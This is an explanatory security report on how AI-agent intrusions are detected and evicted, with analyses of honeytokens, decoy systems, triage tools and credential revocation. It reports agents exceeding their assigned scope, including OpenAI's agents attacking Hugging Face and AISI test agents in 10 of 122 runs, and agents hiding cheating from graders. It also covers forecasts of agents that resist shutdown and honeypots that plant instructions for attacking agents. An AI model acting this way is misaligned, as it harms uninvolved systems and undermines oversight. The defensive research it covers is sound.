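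Elastic lists other signs of an agent at work that Hugging Face's responders noticed. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, sometimes seconds apart, because several worked in parallel or because one had lost track. They issued malformed or pointless commands right after skilled steps. Their search terms revealed the name of the test they were trying to pass, and they left encryption keys behind. Elastic advises using such signs to interpret other alerts, but not blocking activity because of these signs alone. This is sensible because badly written scripts also repeat actions and produce errors.

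| Trace | Where a defender might see it | Will better models remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| High volume | Login and activity records | Partly; it also depends on how many agents run |
| Repeated failures and malformed commands | Login records and command logs | Mostly |
| Invented credentials | Failed logins to accounts that do not exist | Mostly |
| Calls to model services | The victim's network records, in some intrusions | No, but privately run models will |
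| Written notes | Usually only on the intruder's systems | No |

Failures should become rarer as models improve. In AISI's tests of narrow hacking skills, the six longest tasks would each take a human expert more than eight hours. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 had completed five every time. Nobody was defending those systems, so agents may still fail more often against a company that responds to an attack. Invented credentials, which GTG-1002's operators had to weed out by hand, should also become less common.

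The volume of activity is less closely tied to skill for AI agents than for human intruders. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when an agent succeeds at a task, it typically takes fewer actions than a person, partly because it has less to look up and often writes working code at the first attempt. A single good agent may therefore be quieter than a single human intruder. The roughly 17,600 actions at Hugging Face came from many agents working at once, often on the same thing. An operator who wants to avoid detection can run fewer agents more slowly, and a rule based only on speed or volume will miss them.

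A victim can see calls to model services only when a program on its own machines contacts a model, and better open-weight models will make such calls even rarer. AISI found that in mid-2026 the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. An intruder who can accept that delay does not need an outside provider. Running a large model inside the victim's network would leave a different trace, since one leading open-weight coding model takes up about 964 gigabytes before compression.

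Agents will probably keep writing notes, because they still need a way to carry information from one session to another. But most victims will never see these notes, because obtaining them depends on luck. Investigators obtained notes or logs when an intruder left an archive online, as in the Taiwan case, or used a machine that somebody else controlled, as in the Hugging Face case.

Whether agents can learn to stay unnoticed matters more than any single trace they leave. McKerchar thinks they will find this difficult to learn because there is no public collection of stealthy intrusions to train on, and training on coding tasks does not reward a model for avoiding detection. Irregular's tests fit this view so far, since GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at multi-stage attacks but hardly better at evasion.

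OpenAI's findings count against the second half of McKerchar's argument. Ordinary training already rewards a model that cheats without the grader noticing, and some of OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from automated graders. OpenAI saw little evidence that the agents tried to fool human reviewers, and the agents discussed their deception openly in their recorded reasoning. Hiding cheating from a grader is still very different from hiding in a company's network for months, but an intruder with an open-weight model could also train it further against copies of commercial detectors.

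### Is this a new detection problem?

The SANS Internet Storm Center takes the most conservative position in the 2026 debate. It wrote of the Hugging Face attack that "the techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not." It argues that AI makes attacks cheaper, faster and larger in scale, but that defenders still need the same fundamentals: isolating anything that runs code, limiting what each credential can do, and watching for machine identities that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human".

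SANS supported its view by noting that the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20% of the tasks in tests such as ExploitGym. That figure is now outdated. OpenAI reported in August that its models had solved 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 78%, at least once. The two figures measure different things, because OpenAI counted any success over many attempts, but an intruder can usually make many attempts too. SANS also advised readers to treat OpenAI's first account as marketing until somebody corroborated it. Hugging Face's recovered logs and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research have since corroborated it.

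Willison called the same attack "very sophisticated", but his view is closer to SANS's than it sounds. Stealing a credential and using it to reach the next machine is an old technique, but finding several unknown software flaws and combining them with stolen credentials takes considerable skill for any attacker.

McKerchar agrees with SANS on the fundamentals and goes further, writing that the attack was loud, that existing detections caught it, and that the same signals reveal human and AI intruders. The last point is well supported, but "caught" overstates the detections' success, because Hugging Face's alert did not page anyone and OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert for 11 days. Not every agent was loud all the time, either. Fortune reports that Carreira, of Hugging Face, saw the agent as somewhat cautious while it worked out what it could do.

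Google describes intruders' move to agents as gradual, according to *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026). Intruders who once asked models for help with research and code are giving agents longer stretches of the work, which could leave defenders less time to respond. This gradual shift can be consistent with Google Threat Intelligence Group's statement in May about the "industrial-scale application of generative models" by intruders, since many intruders may use models heavily while only a few let agents run an operation.

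OpenAI calls the incident a critical shift and argues that defenders should drop three assumptions about sophisticated attacks: that a person directs them continuously, that they proceed one step at a time, and that human attention limits how much they can do. It also accepts that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that limited privileges, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever. OpenAI had an interest in presenting its own failure as a problem for the whole industry, and it sells AI for defensive work, but its agents' behavior did contradict all three assumptions.

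These positions differ more on whether existing security teams can act on what they find than on what they should look for. The most direct evidence comes from AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, which describes a two-week exercise in a copy of AISI's research platform with the same detectors as the live system. AISI gave AI agents an ordinary researcher's access and told them to reach data they were not supposed to see. One model found a five-step route for less than £150 in computing costs.

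A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced one, which scanned the cloud environment and had sensors on the machines, flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected network traffic. Familiar signals therefore revealed the agents, but only to a company that had bought and installed the more advanced system. AISI did not run the same attack with human intruders, so the basic system might have missed human intruders too.

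SANS and McKerchar are right about which events to record, but their argument is weak on response time because the fundamentals were designed for teams that could investigate an alert the next morning. OpenAI's staff had good alerts on 27 June and 19 July but did not stop the agents in time after either.

### The 2028 to 2030 forecast

In March 2026, researchers published a forecast for what they called highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs). Such an agent would run an entire operation without supervision, find its own computing power and money, and resist being shut down. To qualify, it would have to carry out operations at least comparable to what ten experienced hackers could do over several months with a budget of up to $1 million. The researchers expected campaigns against well-defended networks to last weeks or months, and thought such agents might become feasible between 2028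 and 2030.

They based the dates on time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. The researchers chose one working month, about 192 hours, as the threshold. For software work, they started from GPT-5.2's horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes in December 2025. The horizon would have to double about 4.9 times to reach the threshold:

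$$\log_2\left(\frac{192}{6.57}\right) \approx 4.9$$

At one doubling every seven months, the date is late 2028. For hacking tasks, they started from AISI's mid-2025 figure of 1 hour 20 minutes, which would have to double about 7.2 times. At eight months per doubling, the date is the second quarter of 2030. They called the calculation naive and warned that the trend might not hold.

Progress was already faster than they assumed. AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks from eight months to 4.7 in February, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the new trend. AISI also calculated from METR's data that software horizons had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. Putting the faster rates into the same calculation moves both dates forward:

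| Starting point | Original doubling time | Original date | Faster doubling time | Revised date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, 6 h 34 min | 7 months | Late 2028 | 4.2 months | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Hacking tasks, 1 h 20 min | 8 months | Second quarter of 2030 | 4.7 months | Second quarter of 2028 |

The faster rates are for 80% reliability rather than 50%, but METR finds the two trends very similar.

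The forecast's starting point is also uncertain. GPT-5.2 was no longer the leading model when the forecast came out. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but Understanding AI points out that METR's range for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. Even with the original seven-month doubling time, that range means models could reach the one-month threshold anytime from about the start of 2027 to early 2029.

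Nobody can currently check the forecast at 192 hours. METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the longest task in AISI's set is 12 hours.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, though METR also warns that it is often misread as how long an agent can work alone. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, because many agents could share them. Much credential misuse can be divided in this way. Searching 10,000 files for passwords, or trying each stolen key on each system, takes a long time in total but consists of short tasks. A scheduled program can renew a stolen token every hour for a month without any planning. An intruder could therefore keep access for months with agents well below the forecast's threshold.

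Hiding from active defenders for that long is harder, and time horizons don't measure it. The researchers listed long-term secrecy and coordination between many agents among the abilities that the tests covered poorly, and noted that the date would depend on whichever necessary ability developed last.

AI agents coordinated an attack sooner than forecast. According to the forecast, AI systems could not yet fully automate a sophisticated operation. Four months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents shared credentials and divided up work against Hugging Face, with no person directing them. Hugging Face described the intrusion as driven "end to end" by an autonomous agent system.

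The July agents still fell short of a HACCA. They ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense, and Hugging Face removed them within days. Unauthorised activity on OpenAI's own systems lasted more than three weeks, but with interruptions and under several sets of agents. No public case up to December 2026 shows agents that funded themselves and stayed hidden in a defended network for months. The 2028 estimate was too late for short, unsupervised intrusions. It remains a reasonable guess for long, quiet ones, but defenders shouldn't rely on having two more years.

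### Hostile agents and a company's own

Many companies now run their own AI agents, which also work fast, in parallel and at night, under machine identities. A rule that flags all faster-than-human activity would constantly flag these legitimate agents.

AI agents also weaken a better detection method, which is to flag changes in a program's usual behavior. An ordinary program is predictable. A nightly backup, for example, reads the same files with the same credential every night, so any change stands out. An AI agent chooses its own steps and may need a different database for each task. Suppose a company's programs make 200,000 requests a day to the store that holds its passwords and keys, and an intruder with a stolen machine identity makes 200 more. A detector flags any request for a secret that the identity has not used before, which catches 180 of the intruder's requests. If 0.1% of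 legitimate requests are also new, the detector raises 200 false alerts, and nearly half of all alerts are real. If the company replaces many of its fixed programs with agents and the share of new requests rises to 2%, the detector raises 4,000 false alerts, and only about 4% of all alerts are real.

Shared credentials make it even harder to tell agents apart. OpenAI's research agents shared an Artifactory credential, so a login alone was not enough to tell which agent had used it.

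Elastic recommends judging an agent by what it does rather than trusting everything an approved tool starts. It advises keeping alerts on for actions such as collecting credentials or contacting unusual destinations, even when an approved coding assistant is responsible. This will cause some false alarms, because coding assistants sometimes have good reason to read a file with a key in it. Elastic uses connections to well-known model services to learn what is normal on a machine, not as a sign of attack.

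An approved agent can also become an intruder without anyone stealing anything. McKerchar expects companies to use AI widely to test their own defences, and warns that an agent permitted to attack one company may go on to attack its suppliers. The company that launched the agent might see only its scheduled test, even though the supplier would see a real intrusion.

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. AISI was comparing two simulated networks, and each agent was supposed to attack only the one it had been given. Mobile Europe reports that agents went beyond their instructions in 10 of the 122 runs, with 17 instances by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

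Scans, stolen passwords and break-ins were the purpose of the exercise, so AISI's staff would have learned little from an alert about any of them. The same was true of the port sweep at OpenAI on 27 June. During such a test, the target of an action is more informative than the action itself, because an agent trying a stolen password is part of the exercise on the practice network but an intrusion on anyone else's system.

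## Detection and response methods for agent intrusions

AISI could tell whether an agent had exceeded its assigned scope in a test by checking which systems it acted on. A company that knows which systems each account should use can apply the same check to an intruder using a stolen key. By late 2026, companies and researchers had proposed or adopted several methods for detecting and responding to agent intrusions, with evidence ranging from controlled tests to a vendor's assurance.

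| Method | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring machine identities and tokens | An alert in one incident, and a vendor's word for specific rules |
| Rules about outcomes | A vendor's word, and a replay with made-up data |
| Honeytokens | Measurements in one small laboratory |
| Decoy copies of a system | Measurements against two attackers |
| Model-assisted triage | One incident, and a vendor's word |
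| Tracing an alert to its source | Measurements at one large company |
| Reconstructing a whole attack | Measurements on one benchmark |

### Machine identities and token use

Most programs are more predictable than people, so a company can record where each machine identity runs, what it needs to read and who is responsible for it, and raise an alert when its activity doesn't match that record.

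Elastic sells rules of this kind. One flags an access token used from several IP addresses, and another flags a long-term cloud key used from a new address. A third flags the first time a program requests the name of the account its credential belongs to. An attacker who has just found a key often makes this request, whereas a program with a fixed job seldom needs to.

OpenAI's 19 July alert for unusual identity-related calls shows that this approach can work against agents with valid credentials. But this is one incident, and the same monitoring had raised no alert for the previous 11 days. Elastic does not publish detection or false-alarm rates for its rules.

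Rules that check a request's source address don't help when an agent works from the machine that owns the identity. On Hugging Face's dataset servers, the agents' requests came from the expected place, and only their content was unusual. Fortune reports that most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed, and that the agent made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which tests whether an account has permission for a change without making it. A rule that matches only completed changes would miss these requests. Some deployment tools also make dry runs, so a useful rule would cover only identities that have no reason to make them.

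### Rules about outcomes

A rule about an outcome raises an alert when something rare and harmful happens, whichever program did it and whatever steps came before. Elastic recommends watching for four outcomes on servers that process data and on machines that run AI tools:

- a server program starts a command line or a downloader
- a program collects credentials from settings, files or cloud folders
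- somebody uses such credentials in an unusual way, for example to read stored secrets
- a new program, or one started by an AI tool, contacts an unusual destination.

Another Elastic rule detects when an AI tool sets up persistence, for example when a coding assistant makes a program start at every login. Developers trust these assistants and often give them wide permissions, so a company that exempts approved tools from its rules would miss this activity.

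Some of the rules count events. Suppose a build pipeline normally reads five secrets per run. An alert set at 20 secrets in ten minutes would not go off during a normal run, but it would have gone off early while OpenAI's agents were reading 956 secrets. A counting rule would miss the theft of one very valuable secret, so that secret needs its own alert.

Elastic also replayed the Hugging Face attack through its product with mock data. The replay shows how the product would present such an attack to an analyst, but not how often its rules would catch a real attack among a company's ordinary activity. Elastic says it does not claim complete coverage. AISI's exercise on its own cloud is better evidence because real agents set off the alerts, but it was a single exercise.

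### Honeytokens on the intruder's path

An agent that has already found a real credential may never touch a honeytoken. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, observed this in a small test service that held invented records. A debugging page leaked the service's real key, and there were decoys elsewhere on the site. The agent, running on a 9.7-billion-parameter model, took the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy. Ghifiardi ran the test once in each of two set-ups, so the result shows only that an agent can skip decoys.

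Ghifiardi then moved the bait to where the leak had been and compared three versions of the service in 20 sessions each. This time the agent ran on a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model.

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported records | Sessions in which the service locked the agent out |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Contains a honeytoken | 0 of 20 | 19 |

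All of the measurable prevention came from removing the leak. The honeytoken added a reliable alarm and a 15-minute lockout of the client that used it. In the one session without a lockout, the agent read the page but tried a credential that the service did not recognise. Because there were only 20 sessions, the true success rate against the protected versions could be as high as 16%.

In a separate test, Ghifiardi connected a honeypot, a decoy machine that nobody has a reason to use, to the service's access controls. An attacking client with a valid token logged in to the honeypot, and the service refused the client's next export about 0.3 seconds after the login began. Another client completed all 100 of its requests. The timing comes from a single observation on an almost idle system, but the test shows that an alarm can cut off a client before anyone has worked out which credential it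 stole.

The most troubling result came from a test with several agents. A legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it read the debugging page anyway, used the "leaked" key instead and lost its access. A honeytoken's low false-alarm rate is therefore less certain in a company that runs its own AI agents. If a company runs 5,000 agent tasks a day and one in 1,000 uses the honeytoken, it gets five false alarms a day. The company could still check each alarm, but it could no longer treat every one as proof of an intruder.

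Honeytokens also have to look genuine. *PHANTOM* (2026) criticises existing services for generating the same kinds of fake credential for everyone, and describes a generator that tailors them to a particular organisation. Tailoring should matter more as agents get better at comparing what they find, but nobody has measured how much it helps against a capable agent.

### Decoy copies of a system

A company can also let an intruder continue the attack on a copy of its system. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a defence for web applications. Before an application goes live, two AI agents read its code, list up to ten places where an attack is likely, and plan fake pages and honeytokens. During an attack, an ordinary program called a router follows this plan without calling a model.

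The router first marks a client as suspect, for instance after a burst of requests for nonexistent pages. If the client uses a honeytoken, opens a fake page or attacks one of the predicted places, the router treats it as a confirmed attacker. It then sends all the client's later requests to a separate copy of the application, which has its own storage and a fake secret.

Roh and colleagues tested this against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and against ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that criminals and spies used in real intrusions within weeks of its release in July 2026.

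| Attacker | Tasks | Real system compromised, no defence | Real system compromised, with the defence | Attack worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) | 14 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The router typically needed five or six requests and less than half a minute to confirm that ARTEX was an attacker. In many runs ARTEX still found a working attack, but it was attacking the copy. The new tasks are the fairest test because Roh and colleagues designed the defence using the other 40.

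The copy also misled ARTEX, which reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs with a deceptive defence (including runs with an extended version). Five of those reports correctly identified something else as a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, so defenders can't count on deception fooling every agent.

Roh and colleagues did not compare their defence with blocking the clients that the router confirmed, which might have protected the real system just as well. The router's task was also easy in these tests, because all of an attacker's requests arrived at an entrance that nobody else used. In practice, an attacker who changes address would start again as a new client, and the marimo intruder used 11 addresses in 22 seconds. The tests covered only attacks on single web applications, so they did not measure how well a decoy network holds an agent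 that logs in with an employee's password.

Decoys without a router leave the real system within the agent's reach. Roh and colleagues cite AgentTrap, which places fake weak points beside the real one and reduced successful attacks only from 95.8% to 79.2%. AgentSnare did much better, with no compromise of the real system on 15 tasks. It builds decoys during the attack to suit what the agent has done so far.

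Some honeypots contain hidden instructions that may cause an attacking agent to reveal itself or abandon its work. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions, and attacking agents can recognise and avoid honeypots. One system, Mantis, has a mode that leads the agent to compromise the machine it is attacking from. This is risky because the machine may belong to somebody else. For example, OpenAI's agents worked partly from a container that an uninvolved Modal customer was renting.

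### Model-assisted triage

Triage means deciding which alerts to look at first. In model-assisted triage, a language model reads the alerts along with the surrounding records, groups the alerts that seem to belong to one attack, and ranks the groups. This suits agent intrusions because one agent can set off dozens of alerts that each look minor on their own.

The main evidence from a real agent intrusion comes from Hugging Face, and it is mixed. The company credits its model with finding the attack, but no one was alerted in time. Elastic sells a similar feature and advertises that AI agents cut its own team's triage time from 30 minutes to under three. That figure is the vendor's own claim, and it doesn't measure how many real attacks the model ranked too low.

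One of Elastic's rules groups alerts by machine. This works when an agent does a lot on one server, but the agents at Hugging Face ran commands on 41 servers. Grouping alerts by credential as well would connect more of their activity.

### Tracing an alert to its source

After an alert, responders need to know how the intruder got in. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SherAgent*, built a system for this with the security team of a large internet company. It works backwards from the alert in a loop:

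1. A language model decides what to look for and fills in a prepared database query, so that it can't search everything at once.
2. The model reads the results and keeps up to three events that could explain the alert.
3. The system adds these to a tree of the investigation, checks that they fit, and either names the source or chooses the next branch.

If a query finds nothing useful, SherAgent widens it, for example from a file's name to the folder that contained it. This helps when records are missing. In one case, a downloader had fetched an archive containing a text file, which somebody then renamed as a Python script and ran. The log had no record of Python running the script, so methods that follow only recorded links stopped at an ordinary Windows program. SherAgent found the renaming in the text of a command and traced the file back to the download.

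Li and colleagues compared the systems on 175 alerts whose true source their analysts could establish. SherAgent found the source in 92.2% of cases, the company's existing model-based tool in 61.1%, and the best earlier academic method, DepImpact, in 28.5%. SherAgent's lead over DepImpact depends heavily on the choice of cases. DepImpact found the source in all 50 cases with complete records and in none of the 125 with gaps. Only 11.4% of the company's ordinary cases have gaps, and with that mix the same results would give about 98% for SherAgent and 89% for DepImpact. But the comparison counts DepImpact as successful even when it names wrong sources alongside the right one, as it did in at least 41 of its 50 successes. An analyst would still have much of the work to do in those cases.

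Another 25 alerts had no source that anyone could find. In each of three test runs, SherAgent gave a false source for two or three of them, while the older tool did so for 17 to 22. A false source is worse than no answer because responders may close the wrong entry point and think they have finished.

SherAgent has since handled 53,849 alerts in live use, at about 10 cents and less than four minutes each. Analysts checked 980 of the results and found more than 96% correct. These are the best measurements for any method in this section, but they come from one company, and most of the alerts concerned common problems such as hijacked servers that mine cryptocurrency. Li and colleagues did not test SherAgent on an intrusion by an AI agent.

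Expired records caused 61.8% of the failures, and the model's unfounded conclusions caused only 3.6%. Keeping login and cloud records for longer may therefore help more than using a better model. An intruder can also put misleading text in a command, which the model later reads in the log. Li and colleagues suggest removing parts of a command that have no effect and checking each claim against the rest of the investigation, but they report no test of either.

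### Reconstructing the whole attack

To find every stolen credential, responders need to know an attack's intermediate steps as well as its source. Chen and colleagues built the CyberClear benchmark to measure how well AI agents can recover those steps.

CyberClear has 450 cases from two public collections of attack records, 318 with single-step attacks and 132 with multi-step attacks. An agent receives the defender's logs, which average about 531,000 characters, with no hint about what happened. It has to draw a graph of the accounts, programs and files involved, with the order of events and the evidence for each. Another model compares this graph with a reference and gives five scores between 0 and 1.

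| What the score covers | Best result |
|---|---|
| Individual actions | 0.890 |
| The set of steps, in any order | 0.771 |
| The steps in the right order, with the right causes | 0.648 |
| Details of accounts, files and links | 0.612 |
| The overall story | 0.726 |

Chen and colleagues tested 11 agent systems, each with three models. Their own system, CyberProvenance, re-runs the suspected steps in an isolated environment and corrects its graph if they do not produce matching records. It scored highest on every metric except the one that ignores step order, but its average fell from 0.84–0.87 on single-step attacks to 0.69–0.73 on longer ones.

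The agents are better at recognising actions than at explaining what caused them. In one case, an agent system concluded that Python had started a program, but the log showed that a command line had started it. In a credential theft, a similar mistake could lead staff to reset the wrong account.

These scores are averages of partial credit, so 0.648 does not mean that 65% of the graphs were right. They also depend on models at every stage, since Claude Opus 4.8 drew the reference graphs, GPT-4o checked them before experts reviewed them, and GLM-5.2 did the scoring. Only ten of the cases are in the hardest group. SherAgent's 92.2% is not comparable with these scores because SherAgent only had to find the source.

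### Sixty stolen credentials

Suppose an agent gains 10 valid credentials an hour and the company notices after six hours, when the agent holds 60. If staff can find and revoke six an hour, the agent's total still grows by four an hour and reaches 100 ten hours later. If the company instead brings in extra staff and revokes 12 an hour, the total falls by only two an hour and takes 30 hours to reach zero.

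The table shows how many valid credentials the agent holds under different responses. Isolation here means cutting the affected systems off from the network so the agent cannot steal more credentials from them.

| Response | At detection | After 1 hour | After 5 hours | After 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke 6 an hour | 60 | 64 | 80 | 100 |
| Revoke all 60 at once, then 6 an hour | 0 | 4 | 20 | 40 |
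| Isolate, then revoke 6 an hour | 60 | 54 | 30 | 0 |
| Isolate and revoke all 60 at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-hour tokens, no other response | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One-hour tokens, then isolate | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bulk revocation and isolation work best together. If credentials are revoked but the agent still has a way in, it soon collects more. Isolation alone prevents that, but the agent can still use the credentials it already holds on any service outside the isolated systems for up to ten hours.

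If an agent takes 60 of the 400 credentials on the affected systems, staff seldom know which 60. They may have to revoke all 400, and every program that uses one stops until it gets a replacement. A company that can issue replacements automatically can accept this disruption much sooner than one where engineers have to edit settings by hand.

Short-lived tokens help before anyone has noticed the theft. If every token expires an hour after the agent steals it, the agent holds at most an hour's worth:

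$$10 \text{ per hour} \times 1 \text{ hour} = 10$$

With 24-hour tokens, the agent would still hold all 60 after six hours. Short lifetimes limit how many valid tokens the agent holds at once, but they do not remove it, and it can keep stealing new ones. They also fail if the agent steals a refresh token or another credential that can obtain new tokens.

The count weights all credentials equally, but one administrator's token may be more useful to an attacker than the other 59 combined. A team that can revoke only six credentials an hour should therefore start with those that allow someone to create accounts or read other secrets.

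An agent that has stolen a signing key can forge a new credential within seconds, even after staff revoke all 60 existing ones. Isolation blocks forged tokens only while the isolation lasts, so the company also has to replace the key, which OpenAI had not yet done on 19 July.

### An order for eviction

Nobody has tested different orders of eviction against AI agents in a controlled way. The cases and the arithmetic above support this one:

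1. Save the logs and any files the intruder left, since later steps may destroy them.
2. Find the way in, and list everything the intruder added, including accounts, login keys, enrolled devices, connected applications and scheduled jobs.
3. List every credential and signing key the intruder could have copied.
4. Cut all of this access in one operation. Close the way in, disable the additions, replace the signing keys and revoke the credentials.
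5. Rebuild the affected machines and issue new credentials only to clean ones.
6. Watch for any attempt to return.

Staff look for all of an intruder's access before removing any of it, because any access they miss keeps working and a partial removal warns the intruder. Li and colleagues write that the logistics company Toll Group did not find the original way in after a ransomware attack in early 2020, so the attackers could stay. A second attack that May took 200 gigabytes of data. At the company Li and colleagues studied, some alerts kept coming back for more than seven days, which suggests that earlier clean-ups had also missed the source.

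The list of what the agents added should cover more than accounts. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents created public load balancers, which pass internet traffic to machines behind them, and may have exposed part of the company's internal systems. Removing every account the agents had created would have left the load balancers in place. OpenAI then blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers in its research environment.

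A long search does more harm when the intruder is an agent, because it can steal many credentials in that time. An agent taking 10 credentials an hour would take 30 more during three hours of quiet investigation, while a human team taking one a day would do much less damage. If the agent is still collecting credentials, it makes sense to isolate the affected systems first and search afterwards, even though this reveals that the intrusion has been detected. During its response, OpenAI initially blocked all outbound network access from its research workloads.

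The revoked credentials help with the last step. Once the rightful owners have replacements, an attempt to use an old credential means that either a forgotten program or the intruder still has a copy. The company can keep alerts for these attempts running for years at little cost. In late 2025, an intruder still had AWS keys that probably leaked in 2022.

### Automatic shutdown and false alarms

OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests on 19 July, and by then the agents had read the 956 secrets. An automatic system could have responded within seconds, but it would also respond to every false alarm.

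Suppose a company suffers one serious agent intrusion a year, and an immediate response would save it $2 million. Its login detector raises 100 false alerts a day, or 36,500 a year. Shutting down a major system after each one, at a cost of $50,000 each time, would cost more than $1.8 billion a year. Locking one account for 15 minutes, at a cost of $20 each time, would cost $730,000 a year, so that automatic response would be worth having. But somebody would have to check the alert within those 15 minutes, or the system would have to extend the lock, because otherwise the intruder could wait for it to expire.

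A more reliable alarm can justify a stronger response. Ten false alarms a year from a honeytoken would cost $500,000 if each triggered the full shutdown, and the company would still save money overall. If its own agents set off the honeytoken five times a day, as in the earlier example, the cost would be about $91 million a year. Ghifiardi therefore recommends narrow, reversible responses, even for honeytokens.

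In some organizations, locking an account because of a false alarm can do more harm than the financial cost suggests. A hospital, for example, cannot let an unreliable alarm lock the account that supplies patient records to its wards. An intruder might also trigger false alarms on purpose to lock out responders. Organizations can reduce these risks by deciding in advance which accounts the system may never lock automatically, and by keeping a separate, well-protected way for responders to get in.

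Defenders also have to identify the client correctly. Ghifiardi warns that locking out an internet address can affect other people who share it. Roh and colleagues' router never moves a client from the copy back to the real application, so a customer wrongly identified as an attacker could place an order in the copy that the seller would never receive. The customer might not learn of the mistake until the goods failed to arrive.

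Letting an AI agent choose the response adds another risk, because the agent needs powerful credentials to lock accounts and isolate machines. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers on security agents and concludes that researchers have built agents that can act, but have not yet set firm limits on their authority or made their behaviour auditable. A safer arrangement for now is to let a model gather evidence and recommend a response, while an ordinary program with a short list of permitted actions carries it out. That program could be allowed to lock an account for 15 minutes, but not to delete the account or switch off the logs.
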